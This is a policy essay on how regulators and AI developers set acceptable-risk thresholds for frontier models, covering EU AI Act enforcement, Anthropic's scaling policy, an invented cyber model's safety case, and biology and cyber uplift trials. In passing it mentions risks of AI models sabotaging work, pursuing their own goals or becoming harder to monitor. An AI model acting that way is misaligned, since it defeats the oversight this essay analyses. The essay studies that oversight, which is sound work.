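The same problem arises over time. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises expected deaths from biological attacks by no more than 10 per cent over the level reached with the last approved model. If expected deaths start at 10 a year and every release uses the full allowance, they reach 10 × 1.1^*n* a year after *n* releases.

| Releases approved | Expected deaths a year | Extra deaths since the start | Added by the latest release |
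|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 15.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 57.3 | 6.1 |

A regulator with an absolute tolerance of 15 extra deaths would have stopped at the tenth release. Five developers that each released two models a year would reach the tenth release in 12 months. A regulator that looked only at the latest step would never see an increase above 10 per cent, even though each step added more deaths than the one before.

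Statisticians call the equivalent problem in drug trials "biocreep". If each new drug can be slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that barely works. Researchers can limit this by comparing each new drug with the best treatment known instead of the most recent one.

For AI, the equivalent is a baseline with a fixed date. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. But comparing a new model with a fixed baseline no longer measures what the formula requires, because criminals in 2026 can use the models of 2025 even if the new model is refused.

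Defenders of the cost-based approach can account for harm that accumulates across releases by applying the formula to the whole policy instead of to each release. Approving a model raises the baseline for the next one, and *L* should include that effect. The regulator could set a total allowance for added harm and deduct the harm each approval adds. That total is an absolute tolerance, which the approach was meant to make unnecessary, although the regulator could still choose it by weighing costs and benefits.

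### Very large losses and very uncertain benefits

A possible catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose a safe model would bring benefits of $10 billion and a dangerous one could cause losses of $100 trillion. The cutoff is then a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model is dangerous. An analyst who also counted the loss of future generations might make the losses a thousand times larger, which would lower the cutoff to 1 in 10 million. Nobody could show that a general-purpose model was that unlikely to be dangerous, so the regulator would refuse every one.

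Wrong refusals can also do great harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that abilities useful to attackers also help defenders find and repair flaws, and that defenders have a brief opportunity to get ahead. If so, withholding a model could leave hospitals and power stations exposed when attackers get a similar one. OpenAI sells such models, so it has an interest in making *B*, the harm from a wrong refusal, look large, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. When either mistake could lead to disaster, the cutoff depends on the ratio between two guesses about how much harm each would do.

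Even without catastrophes, that ratio is very uncertain. If analysts estimate that *L* is 99 times *B*, but could be wrong about each by a factor of ten in either direction, the cutoff could be anything from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent.

Analysts can still run the formula backwards, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did, to work out what a decision implies about the relative harm of the two errors. A regulator that refuses a model with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous implies that a wrong approval would be at least 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Others can then say whether they agree. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes compulsory vetting, complains that the US government withheld models and later let them return, yet "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release". Publishing even rough estimates of *p*, *B* and *L* would answer that complaint.

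The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A patient who takes a risky cancer drug stands to gain from it and usually has some say in whether to take it. But if criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. They won't be persuaded that approving the model was fair just because the total gains outweighed the total losses.

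One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. This may work for ordinary losses, and it would also give developers a reason to estimate *L* carefully. But *Certified Safe* points out that negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the models well, and that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid the victims.

### Partial approval and the value of waiting

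Besides full approval and refusal, a regulator can approve a model with conditions or postpone the decision and ask for another test. *Certified Safe* proposes that each approved model come with a document specifying how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must stay in place. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it gave vetted security workers more of Astra's abilities than it gave ordinary users.

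Suppose the model from the earlier example, which would bring benefits of $10 million if safe and cause a loss of $990 million if dangerous, has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it only to vetted users would keep 40 per cent of the benefits and expose the public to 2 per cent of the loss. The regulator could instead use the test that flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. Testing would take a month and cost $1 million in delayed benefits.

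| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Approve for everyone | $19.8 million |
| Refuse | $9.8 million |
| Approve for vetted users only | $6.3 million |
| Test for a month, then approve if the model passes | $3.4 million |

Refusing is better than full approval here, as the 1 per cent cutoff implies, but worse than either alternative. The test remains the best choice as long as the delay costs less than about $4.1 million. The regulator could also approve the model for vetted users during the month of testing to recover some of the lost benefit.

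This reply works best when the regulator can reverse an approval. *Certified Safe* would give the regulator the power to order recalls, and compares this with the US aviation authority's grounding of Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, although this doesn't undo harm already done with it. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw it. Extra evidence before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models, and a regulator should accept a longer delay to get it.

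A cautious official can always ask for another month of tests, and the public will rarely notice the benefits it loses in the meantime. If those losses count, a further test is worth running only if at least one possible result would change the decision, and if the improvement in the decision would outweigh the harm from the delay.

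## Judging the developer's justification instead of a fixed line

An official who can always ask for another test needs some idea of how much evidence is enough. Under the fifth approach, the developer must answer that question first by proposing a threshold, explaining why a model that meets it is safe enough, and defending the explanation to an authority.

Supporters of this approach think the science is too unsettled to write a cutoff into law. Tests quickly stop being useful, as OpenAI suspected two of its biology tests had by the time it assessed Astra. Official documents change more slowly. The European Commission promises to review the EU's Code of Practice at least every two years. A developer also knows its model better than officials do, and it can replace a poor test without waiting for a legislature. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls it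 "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology moves this fast, but wants developers to disclose far more of the judgements behind their own standards.

### Commitment 4, step by step

The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Commitment 4 covers how they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

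The developer first defines "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk it has identified. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, every developer has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, although the developer may add the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The developer must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

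Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, defines two tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches tier 1 if it can take control of at least half of the practice networks that imitate small companies. It reaches tier 2 if it can take control of at least a tenth of a harder set that imitates large companies. Heron took control of 60 per cent of the small networks, so it is in tier 1. If it had also reached tier 2, its developer would have had to define a third tier.

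Under this rule, a company whose model reaches the top tier of its scale has to add a higher one. If OpenAI used High and Critical as its tiers under the Code, for example, it would have to add a tier above Critical, because Astra has reached Critical.

Next, the developer describes how it will use the tiers and justifies why this keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Knowing that Heron is in tier 1 isn't enough to decide whether to release it. Its developer might argue that a tier 1 model is acceptable as long as refusals and account monitoring keep the extra losses from ransomware below $10 million a year, and cite its estimate of $6 million. It would also have to justify the overall risk, because four risks that are each just under their limits may be unacceptable together.

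The Code doesn't specify a score, a probability, a sum of money or a number of deaths at which a risk stops being acceptable. Developers may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". They must include a safety margin, but the Code doesn't set its size. According to CSET, developers decide for themselves what level of risk they consider acceptable.

In the third step, the decision, the developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary.

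Finally, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must give a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. For Heron, one such condition might be the release of a tool that lets it map a company's network much faster. The developer also includes its test results, at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months.

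The timing limits what the AI Office can do. Developers set out their tiers in a Framework, which they must confirm at least two weeks before release and share within five business days of confirming it. The Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version contains the justification. The AI Office can therefore find out where the line is before release, but release doesn't require its agreement that the model is on the right side. The Code leaves that decision to the developer and has the authority check it, whereas under approval regulation the authority would decide.

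Defining its tiers in advance only partly prevents a developer from adjusting its tolerance to suit a particular release. CSET sees this as a safeguard against such adjustments, but developers may update their Frameworks "as appropriate". Although they have to record what they changed and why, the Code's rules on updates don't set a waiting period between moving a tier and releasing a model.

### What the AI Act adds

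The Code is voluntary, but the EU law behind it, the AI Act, is binding. Article 55 of the Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the models against cyberattacks. The article doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or require developers to stop if they exceed it; those ideas come from the Code.

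Until a European standard replaces the Code, developers may rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55. A developer that doesn't sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had signed nothing. Meta therefore has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough, as well as making the case for each model.

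The Commission says that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, and that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It can therefore enforce the rule against releasing an unacceptable model only indirectly. If Heron's developer found the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, the Commission would probably have to argue that the developer had failed in its legal duty to mitigate systemic risks, and the developer's own Framework would be the best evidence.

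### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself when the documents aren't sufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for these tests and request access to the model, including its source code.

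Article 93 comes closest to letting the Commission refuse a model. The Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It may also request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. If the developer offers its own safeguards in talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make that offer binding. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request.

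The known steps so far have been requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of the most capable models additional questions about Article 55. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Code's examples of what belongs in a Model Report include a model whose written reasoning is less legible, so the Commission can compare the companies' answers with what they had already told it.

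The Commission has also begun to publish documents explaining parts of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company manages risk. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Neither covers where a tier should lie. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a similar interpretation of Commitment 4, or a decision on whether any developer's criteria were good enough.

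The AI Office may not have enough staff to judge developers' justifications. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

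### A safety case for Heron

The justification in a Model Report serves much the same purpose as a safety case, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it and supports each with evidence.

Suppose Heron's developer wants to show that Heron has not reached tier 2. The developer's main claim would be that Heron can't take over a large company's network without expert help. This is the simplest kind of safety case, because a developer that proves a model lacks an ability doesn't have to prove that safeguards will contain it.

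| Claim | Evidence | Where a cutoff comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests cover the realistic ways to attack a large company | Outside experts reviewed past attacks | How unlikely an attack must be before testers can leave it out |
| 2. Heron fails the tests | It took over 1 of 60 practice networks | What success rate counts as failing |
| 3. The testers drew out Heron's best performance | They removed its refusals and gave it a week and good tools for each network | How much more effort an attacker might make |
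| 4. Real networks are at least as hard to take over | Experts compared the practice defences with those of 20 companies | How many companies may have weaker defences |
| 5. Heron won't improve much before the next assessment | The developer will retest it after six months, or sooner if it gets new tools | How much improvement is tolerable in the meantime |

An assessor can challenge any row. The second looks the most solid because it contains a measurement, but it depends on the definition of tier 2, which the developer chose. A model that reaches tier 2 takes over at least 10 per cent of the networks. If Heron's true success rate were exactly 10 per cent, its chance of taking over no more than one network in 60 would be

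0.9^60 + 60 × 0.1 × 0.9^59,

which is about 1.4 per cent. The developer can therefore say with more than 95 per cent confidence that Heron is below tier 2.

If the assessor thinks tier 2 should begin at 5 per cent, the same result no longer rules it out, because a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would take over at most one network in about 19 per cent of such tests. The developer's argument is still sound, but it supports a cutoff that the assessor considers too high.

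The safety case doesn't show which of the two figures is right. That depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, as does the cutoff in Irregular's method.

The assessor also has to decide how sure to be of the whole case. If she is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true. To be 95 per cent sure of them all, she must be about 99 per cent sure of each. A developer can overlook this when it persuades readers of one claim at a time.

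A safety case still has advantages over a pass mark on the same test. A pass mark wouldn't show whether Heron's refusals had held it back on the 60 networks, or whether real companies have weaker defences than those networks. In the safety case, claims 3 and 4 address these problems, and the developer has to defend them. The safety case also expires if a customer connects Heron to a new hacking tool, because claim 5 then fails. The developer has to start again, even though the old score hasn't changed.

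If the developer can't show that Heron lacks the ability, it has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. It then needs to know how much remaining risk is acceptable, a figure OpenAI has not published for Astra.

### Anthropic's move from thresholds to Risk Reports

Anthropic has partly moved from fixed thresholds towards written arguments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, relied on if-then commitments, which tied safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

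Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had described its difficulty with one of its thresholds for AI that can do AI research. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it found that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, although its finding didn't require one. It had faced the same kind of uncertainty over biological weapons a year before, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

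Part of the ambiguity was in the wording. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. The two could differ greatly, since researchers who work twice as fast won't double the pace of progress if they are waiting for computers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the speed of improvement. In version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, it also revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

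So the policy still contains thresholds. Version 3.0 added two kinds of published document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's goals for its safety work. In a Risk Report, Anthropic quantifies the risk from all of its deployed models and must explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

Assessing all the models together improves on judging each release alone, because a series of small increases should show up in the total. Version 3.3 also refined how Anthropic updates its account of an individual model's risks between the regular reports. But the policy sets no total at which Anthropic would have to stop. In a Risk Report, Anthropic could estimate twice as much expected harm as in the previous one and conclude that the benefits had grown as well.

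The Roadmap goals are easier for an outsider to check. Anthropic had met two of them by April. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. But a company can launch a research project without making any of its models safer, so meeting the goals isn't evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

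External review is meant to keep the company from being the only judge of its own argument. Version 3.2, from April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that must also approve some of the Risk Reports, request an outside review of a report. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. An outside reviewer can find a missing attack route or an overconfident estimate that the report's writers had stopped noticing. However, Anthropic still picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and its summary of the change doesn't mention any power for reviewers to block a release.

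### Promises that change

The obvious objection is that a company can rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's record of its revisions gives this some support.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several failures to meet the letter of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety buffer the policy described. The new version lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

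On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop, but the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable in absolute terms.

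Martino Lena similarly complains that too much depends on a company's goodwill. Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been defensible, but no regulator had required the company to justify either.

Anthropic replies that the policy is a "living document", which it revises as the field quickly changes and as it learns from applying the policy. It logs every change in public. It argued that the lapses of 2024 posed minimal risk and that the three-day delay had produced better tests. It also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. It has expanded the channels through which staff can report possible violations. In version 3.1, it stated more clearly that it remains free to pause development whenever it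 thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

The last point is weak, since any company is free to pause, but the rest of the reply is stronger. A threshold that nobody can apply with confidence doesn't protect the public much, because the company can always conclude that its model hasn't quite crossed it. An honest report of a large and uncertain risk would be more useful. But the log of changes only lets outsiders see that a promise has weakened. Someone other than the company needs the power to object, which the EU's arrangement is supposed to provide.

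### Refusing a well-written case

An authority can reject a bad argument without setting its own cutoff. Suppose the AI Office reads the case for Heron and notices that none of the 60 practice networks could be attacked through a stolen employee password. Claim 1 would then be false, regardless of how much risk anyone considers tolerable. The AI Office could also find that the developer had broken its own Framework, or that one of the developer's listed conditions for withdrawing the justification had already occurred.

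The AI Office could miss such errors if it read only a few records. If the test software had crashed in a tenth of Heron's attempts and the developer had counted those as failures, Heron would look weaker than it is. Five randomly chosen records would contain no crash 59 per cent of the time. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for more records, and 29 would give it a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. The AI Office could also run its own tests under Article 92. If Heron took control of 9 networks out of a fresh set of 60, claim 2 would fail, however well the developer had argued for it.

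The AI Office can make comparisons too, because it receives reports from every signatory with a model in this class. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, interprets in its template as one at the forefront of research and beyond best practice. If five companies test for stolen passwords and Heron's developer doesn't, the Office has a reason to object. Comparison works well for methods but less well for tolerances, because if all the companies accept too much risk, none of them will stand out.

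Judging the developer's justification is hardest when the developer has made no mistakes. If Heron's estimate of $6 million is sound, an official who would tolerate no more than $2 million can refuse approval only by saying that the developer's $10 million limit is too high, which means applying her own limit.

Article 93 gives her words to use instead of a number, but they don't remove the problem. If the Commission asked the developer to withdraw Heron, the developer could ask why $6 million was a serious concern when the Commission had left a rival's model with an estimate of $8 million on the market. The Commission might point to better evidence or larger benefits, but without a good answer its decision would look arbitrary. Its first few decisions would set a standard, even if it hadn't meant to write one.

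This may be a reasonable way to set a cutoff, because the authority would see real cases before committing to one and could learn from them which evidence is reliable. But other developers could follow its decisions only if they knew the reasons, and so far most of the material stays private under the Code. CSET notes that companies have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only in limited circumstances, and even then only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

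Martino Lena's proposal would help with this. The AI Office would maintain a public list of the judgements developers make that no test can settle, and developers would have to state what they chose for each. The list would include OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers, because that decision risks overestimating a model's abilities to avoid missing them. For Heron, the entries would include the 10 per cent success rate at which tier 2 begins and the $10 million limit. The list wouldn't prescribe choices, but the AI Office could see if Heron's developer had started tier 2 at 10 per cent while every other developer started it at 2 per cent.

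Whether the authority reads the case before or after release also makes a large difference. If a developer needs permission to release a model, an official who isn't persuaded can refuse, and the developer has to provide more evidence. Under the EU's arrangement, Heron may already be on sale when she reads the case. To have it withdrawn, she has to show why that is necessary, while customers rely on the model and the developer's lawyers defend it.

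## Whether test results predict real harm

However a regulator sets the threshold, the verdict on Heron depends on whether results on practice networks predict harm to real companies. Any pass mark or capability threshold depends on the validity of the test behind it. A test is valid for a purpose if its results justify the conclusion people draw from them. A written driving test, for example, can show whether someone knows the rules of the road, but not whether they can stop on ice.

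The link can break in three places:

- **From test items to the ability.** A model may do well on the questions it was given and badly on others of the same kind, for instance because some of them leaked.
- **From the ability to a real attacker's success.** An attacker has to ask the model the right things, notice when it is wrong, and do whatever it can't.
- **From success to damage.** A burglar who gets into a company's network may find nothing worth stealing, and a company with good backups may recover in a day.

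Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns attackers' success, because that is what uplift trials measure.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

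Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

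This surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

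AI seemed to help with parts of the work. Participants who had it had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the null result rules out

The trial can rule out a large effect for these novices, tasks and models. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate was probably between 2 and 13 per cent, well below the 27 per cent that forecasters predicted.

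The trial by Hong and colleagues can't rule out that AI doubled the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but far fewer people finished than they expected. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Whether the models pass depends on the cutoff. Raman and colleagues would call a model intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points. By a standard calculation, the trial is compatible with a rise of at most about 7 points, so the models pass. If the cutoff is instead a ratio of 2.5, as in the illustrative terrorism case, the models fail to pass because the interval extends just past 2.5, though they would pass with Anthropic's figure of 2.8.

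The models participants could use included Claude Opus 4, which in Anthropic's own trial had raised novices' scores for written attack plans to about 2.5 times the control group's. The two results don't strictly conflict, since 2.5 lies inside Active Site's interval, but Active Site's result offers little support for the idea that the written result carries over to the laboratory.

A null result also goes out of date quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials and method, which needed no laboratory skill. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed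 that only 29 had used a combination that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) finished the task.

The models had often given wrong advice at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Nobody can know how many of the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway. But a regulator who used the 2025 result to clear a 2026 model would be relying partly on errors that developers have since fixed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) similarly warn biosecurity professionals against relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

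### Trials that people can finish at a computer

Other studies found larger effects, mostly on tasks with no hands-on work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recreating a virus and published the result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest of eight sets of biology problems. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

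*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised cybersecurity trial conducted for AISI at the research institute RAND. Participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited people who test companies' defences by attacking them, paired them by experience, and randomly gave one of each pair an AI agent. Everyone then attacked identical practice networks for eight hours.

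| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| AISI | Non-experts | Internet only | Writing a feasible protocol | Odds 4.7 times as high (2.8–7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Accuracy on biology problems | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63–6.87) |
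| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | No AI | Completing the easiest attack | Up 18 points for novices and 5 for technical users; results mostly not significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | No AI | Getting into the internal network | 65% against 15% |

RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals. Treating the two groups in the last row as independent gives an estimated rise of about 20 to 70 points.

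Odds ratios look bigger than the multiples used elsewhere. If 20 per cent of non-experts could write a feasible protocol without AI, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54 per cent could with it, or 2.7 times as many. Some papers also use "uplift" for something that involves no people. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses it to mean a change in a model's benchmark results, and states that this isn't a measure of human capability.

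*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. That seems right for effect sizes, since a ratio of 0.79 and odds of 4.7 measure different things. But the contrast between the kinds of task is still informative because the biology studies used similar generations of models.

### Whether high scores went with large uplift

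By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AISI found that the best models of that year beat its PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on open-ended biology questions. Models with such high scores greatly improved people's performance at answering questions and writing plans, but gave them little or no help in carrying out the work.

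Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Four in ten participants who had access to AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In a study without laboratory work, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

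It would be convenient if benchmarks always overstated the danger, because a regulator could then apply a discount. Yu and colleagues' experiment points the other way. They also ran their AI agent on its own, and it scored 76 points for the security flaws it found, compared with an average of 66 for the testers who had its help and 27 for those who didn't. Yet the agent never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 assisted testers did. Someone who tested only the agent would have concluded that the inner network was safe from it. (The highest individual score, 158, went to a tester without AI, so there was a lot of variation between people.)

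The RAND trial shows how fast the relation between test results and real harm can change. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, mostly as advisers, and almost nobody completed the two harder attacks. Refusals also slowed half of those with AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent that can carry out commands itself, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with simple prompts, for less than $20 in total. RAND published this paper four weeks after the trial's null result.

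On those challenges the attacker's skill hardly matters any more, so a high score for the agent is close to a direct measure of what a novice could do with it. But the challenges had no active defenders, so the result may not hold for a company that monitors its network. Skill may be starting to matter less in biology too. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies have found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this work, but without the numbers its findings are hard to weigh against Active Site's.

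### From success to damage

No trial can measure the last step, so the evidence there consists of forecasts and incidents.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after they learned Active Site's results. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median forecast rose to 0.7 per cent.

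The forecasters therefore associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly a doubling of the risk. The simple formula for permitted uplift assumes that harm rises in proportion to attackers' success, so it would have multiplied the risk from those attackers by five. The two may differ because the forecast also covers accidental releases. If a third of the 0.3 per cent risk came from people whom AI could help, and only that third rose fivefold, the total would be 0.7 per cent. The forecasters may have had other reasons, and their forecasts are still opinions.

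Incident reports should eventually provide firmer evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for biology research with possible weapons uses. These cases don't give a rate of misuse, because they don't show how many people tried or how many Anthropic missed. They also don't show what the scientists could have done without Claude. If next year's report has ten cases, the cause could be more misuse, more users or better monitoring. The cases do suggest that trials with novices leave out an important group, scientists.

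Even good crime statistics could miss the effect of one model. In the invented example, Heron adds 60 ransomware attacks a year, even with its safeguards, in a country that already has 1,000. If attacks occurred independently at a constant rate, the yearly total would stay within about 60 of its average in 19 years out of 20, and real crime varies more than that. A regulator who waited for the harm to appear in the totals might approve several models like Heron before noticing it.

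### When a test saturates

A test is saturated when the models it compares all score close to the maximum. If Heron and a much stronger successor both take over all 40 practice networks, the test can't show which of them could also attack a bank.

This has already happened to much of the evidence developers used to rely on. AISI built two simulated targets, a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on them. AISI later reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. Astra's perfect score on known software flaws is another example.

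The effect of saturation on a verdict depends on what the test measures. If it measures dangerous abilities, every new model exceeds the threshold, so the regulator must either reject them all or stop applying the rule. On a test of refusals, every new model passes, even if it would fail a harder test. Either way, someone has to use judgement to decide what a perfect score means, as happened when OpenAI put experts to work on Astra.

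Biology benchmarks have lost much of their use in the same way. One of the Active Site trial's organisers notes in an essay for METR (2026) that these benchmarks could help clearly rule out risk only while models did worse than experts.

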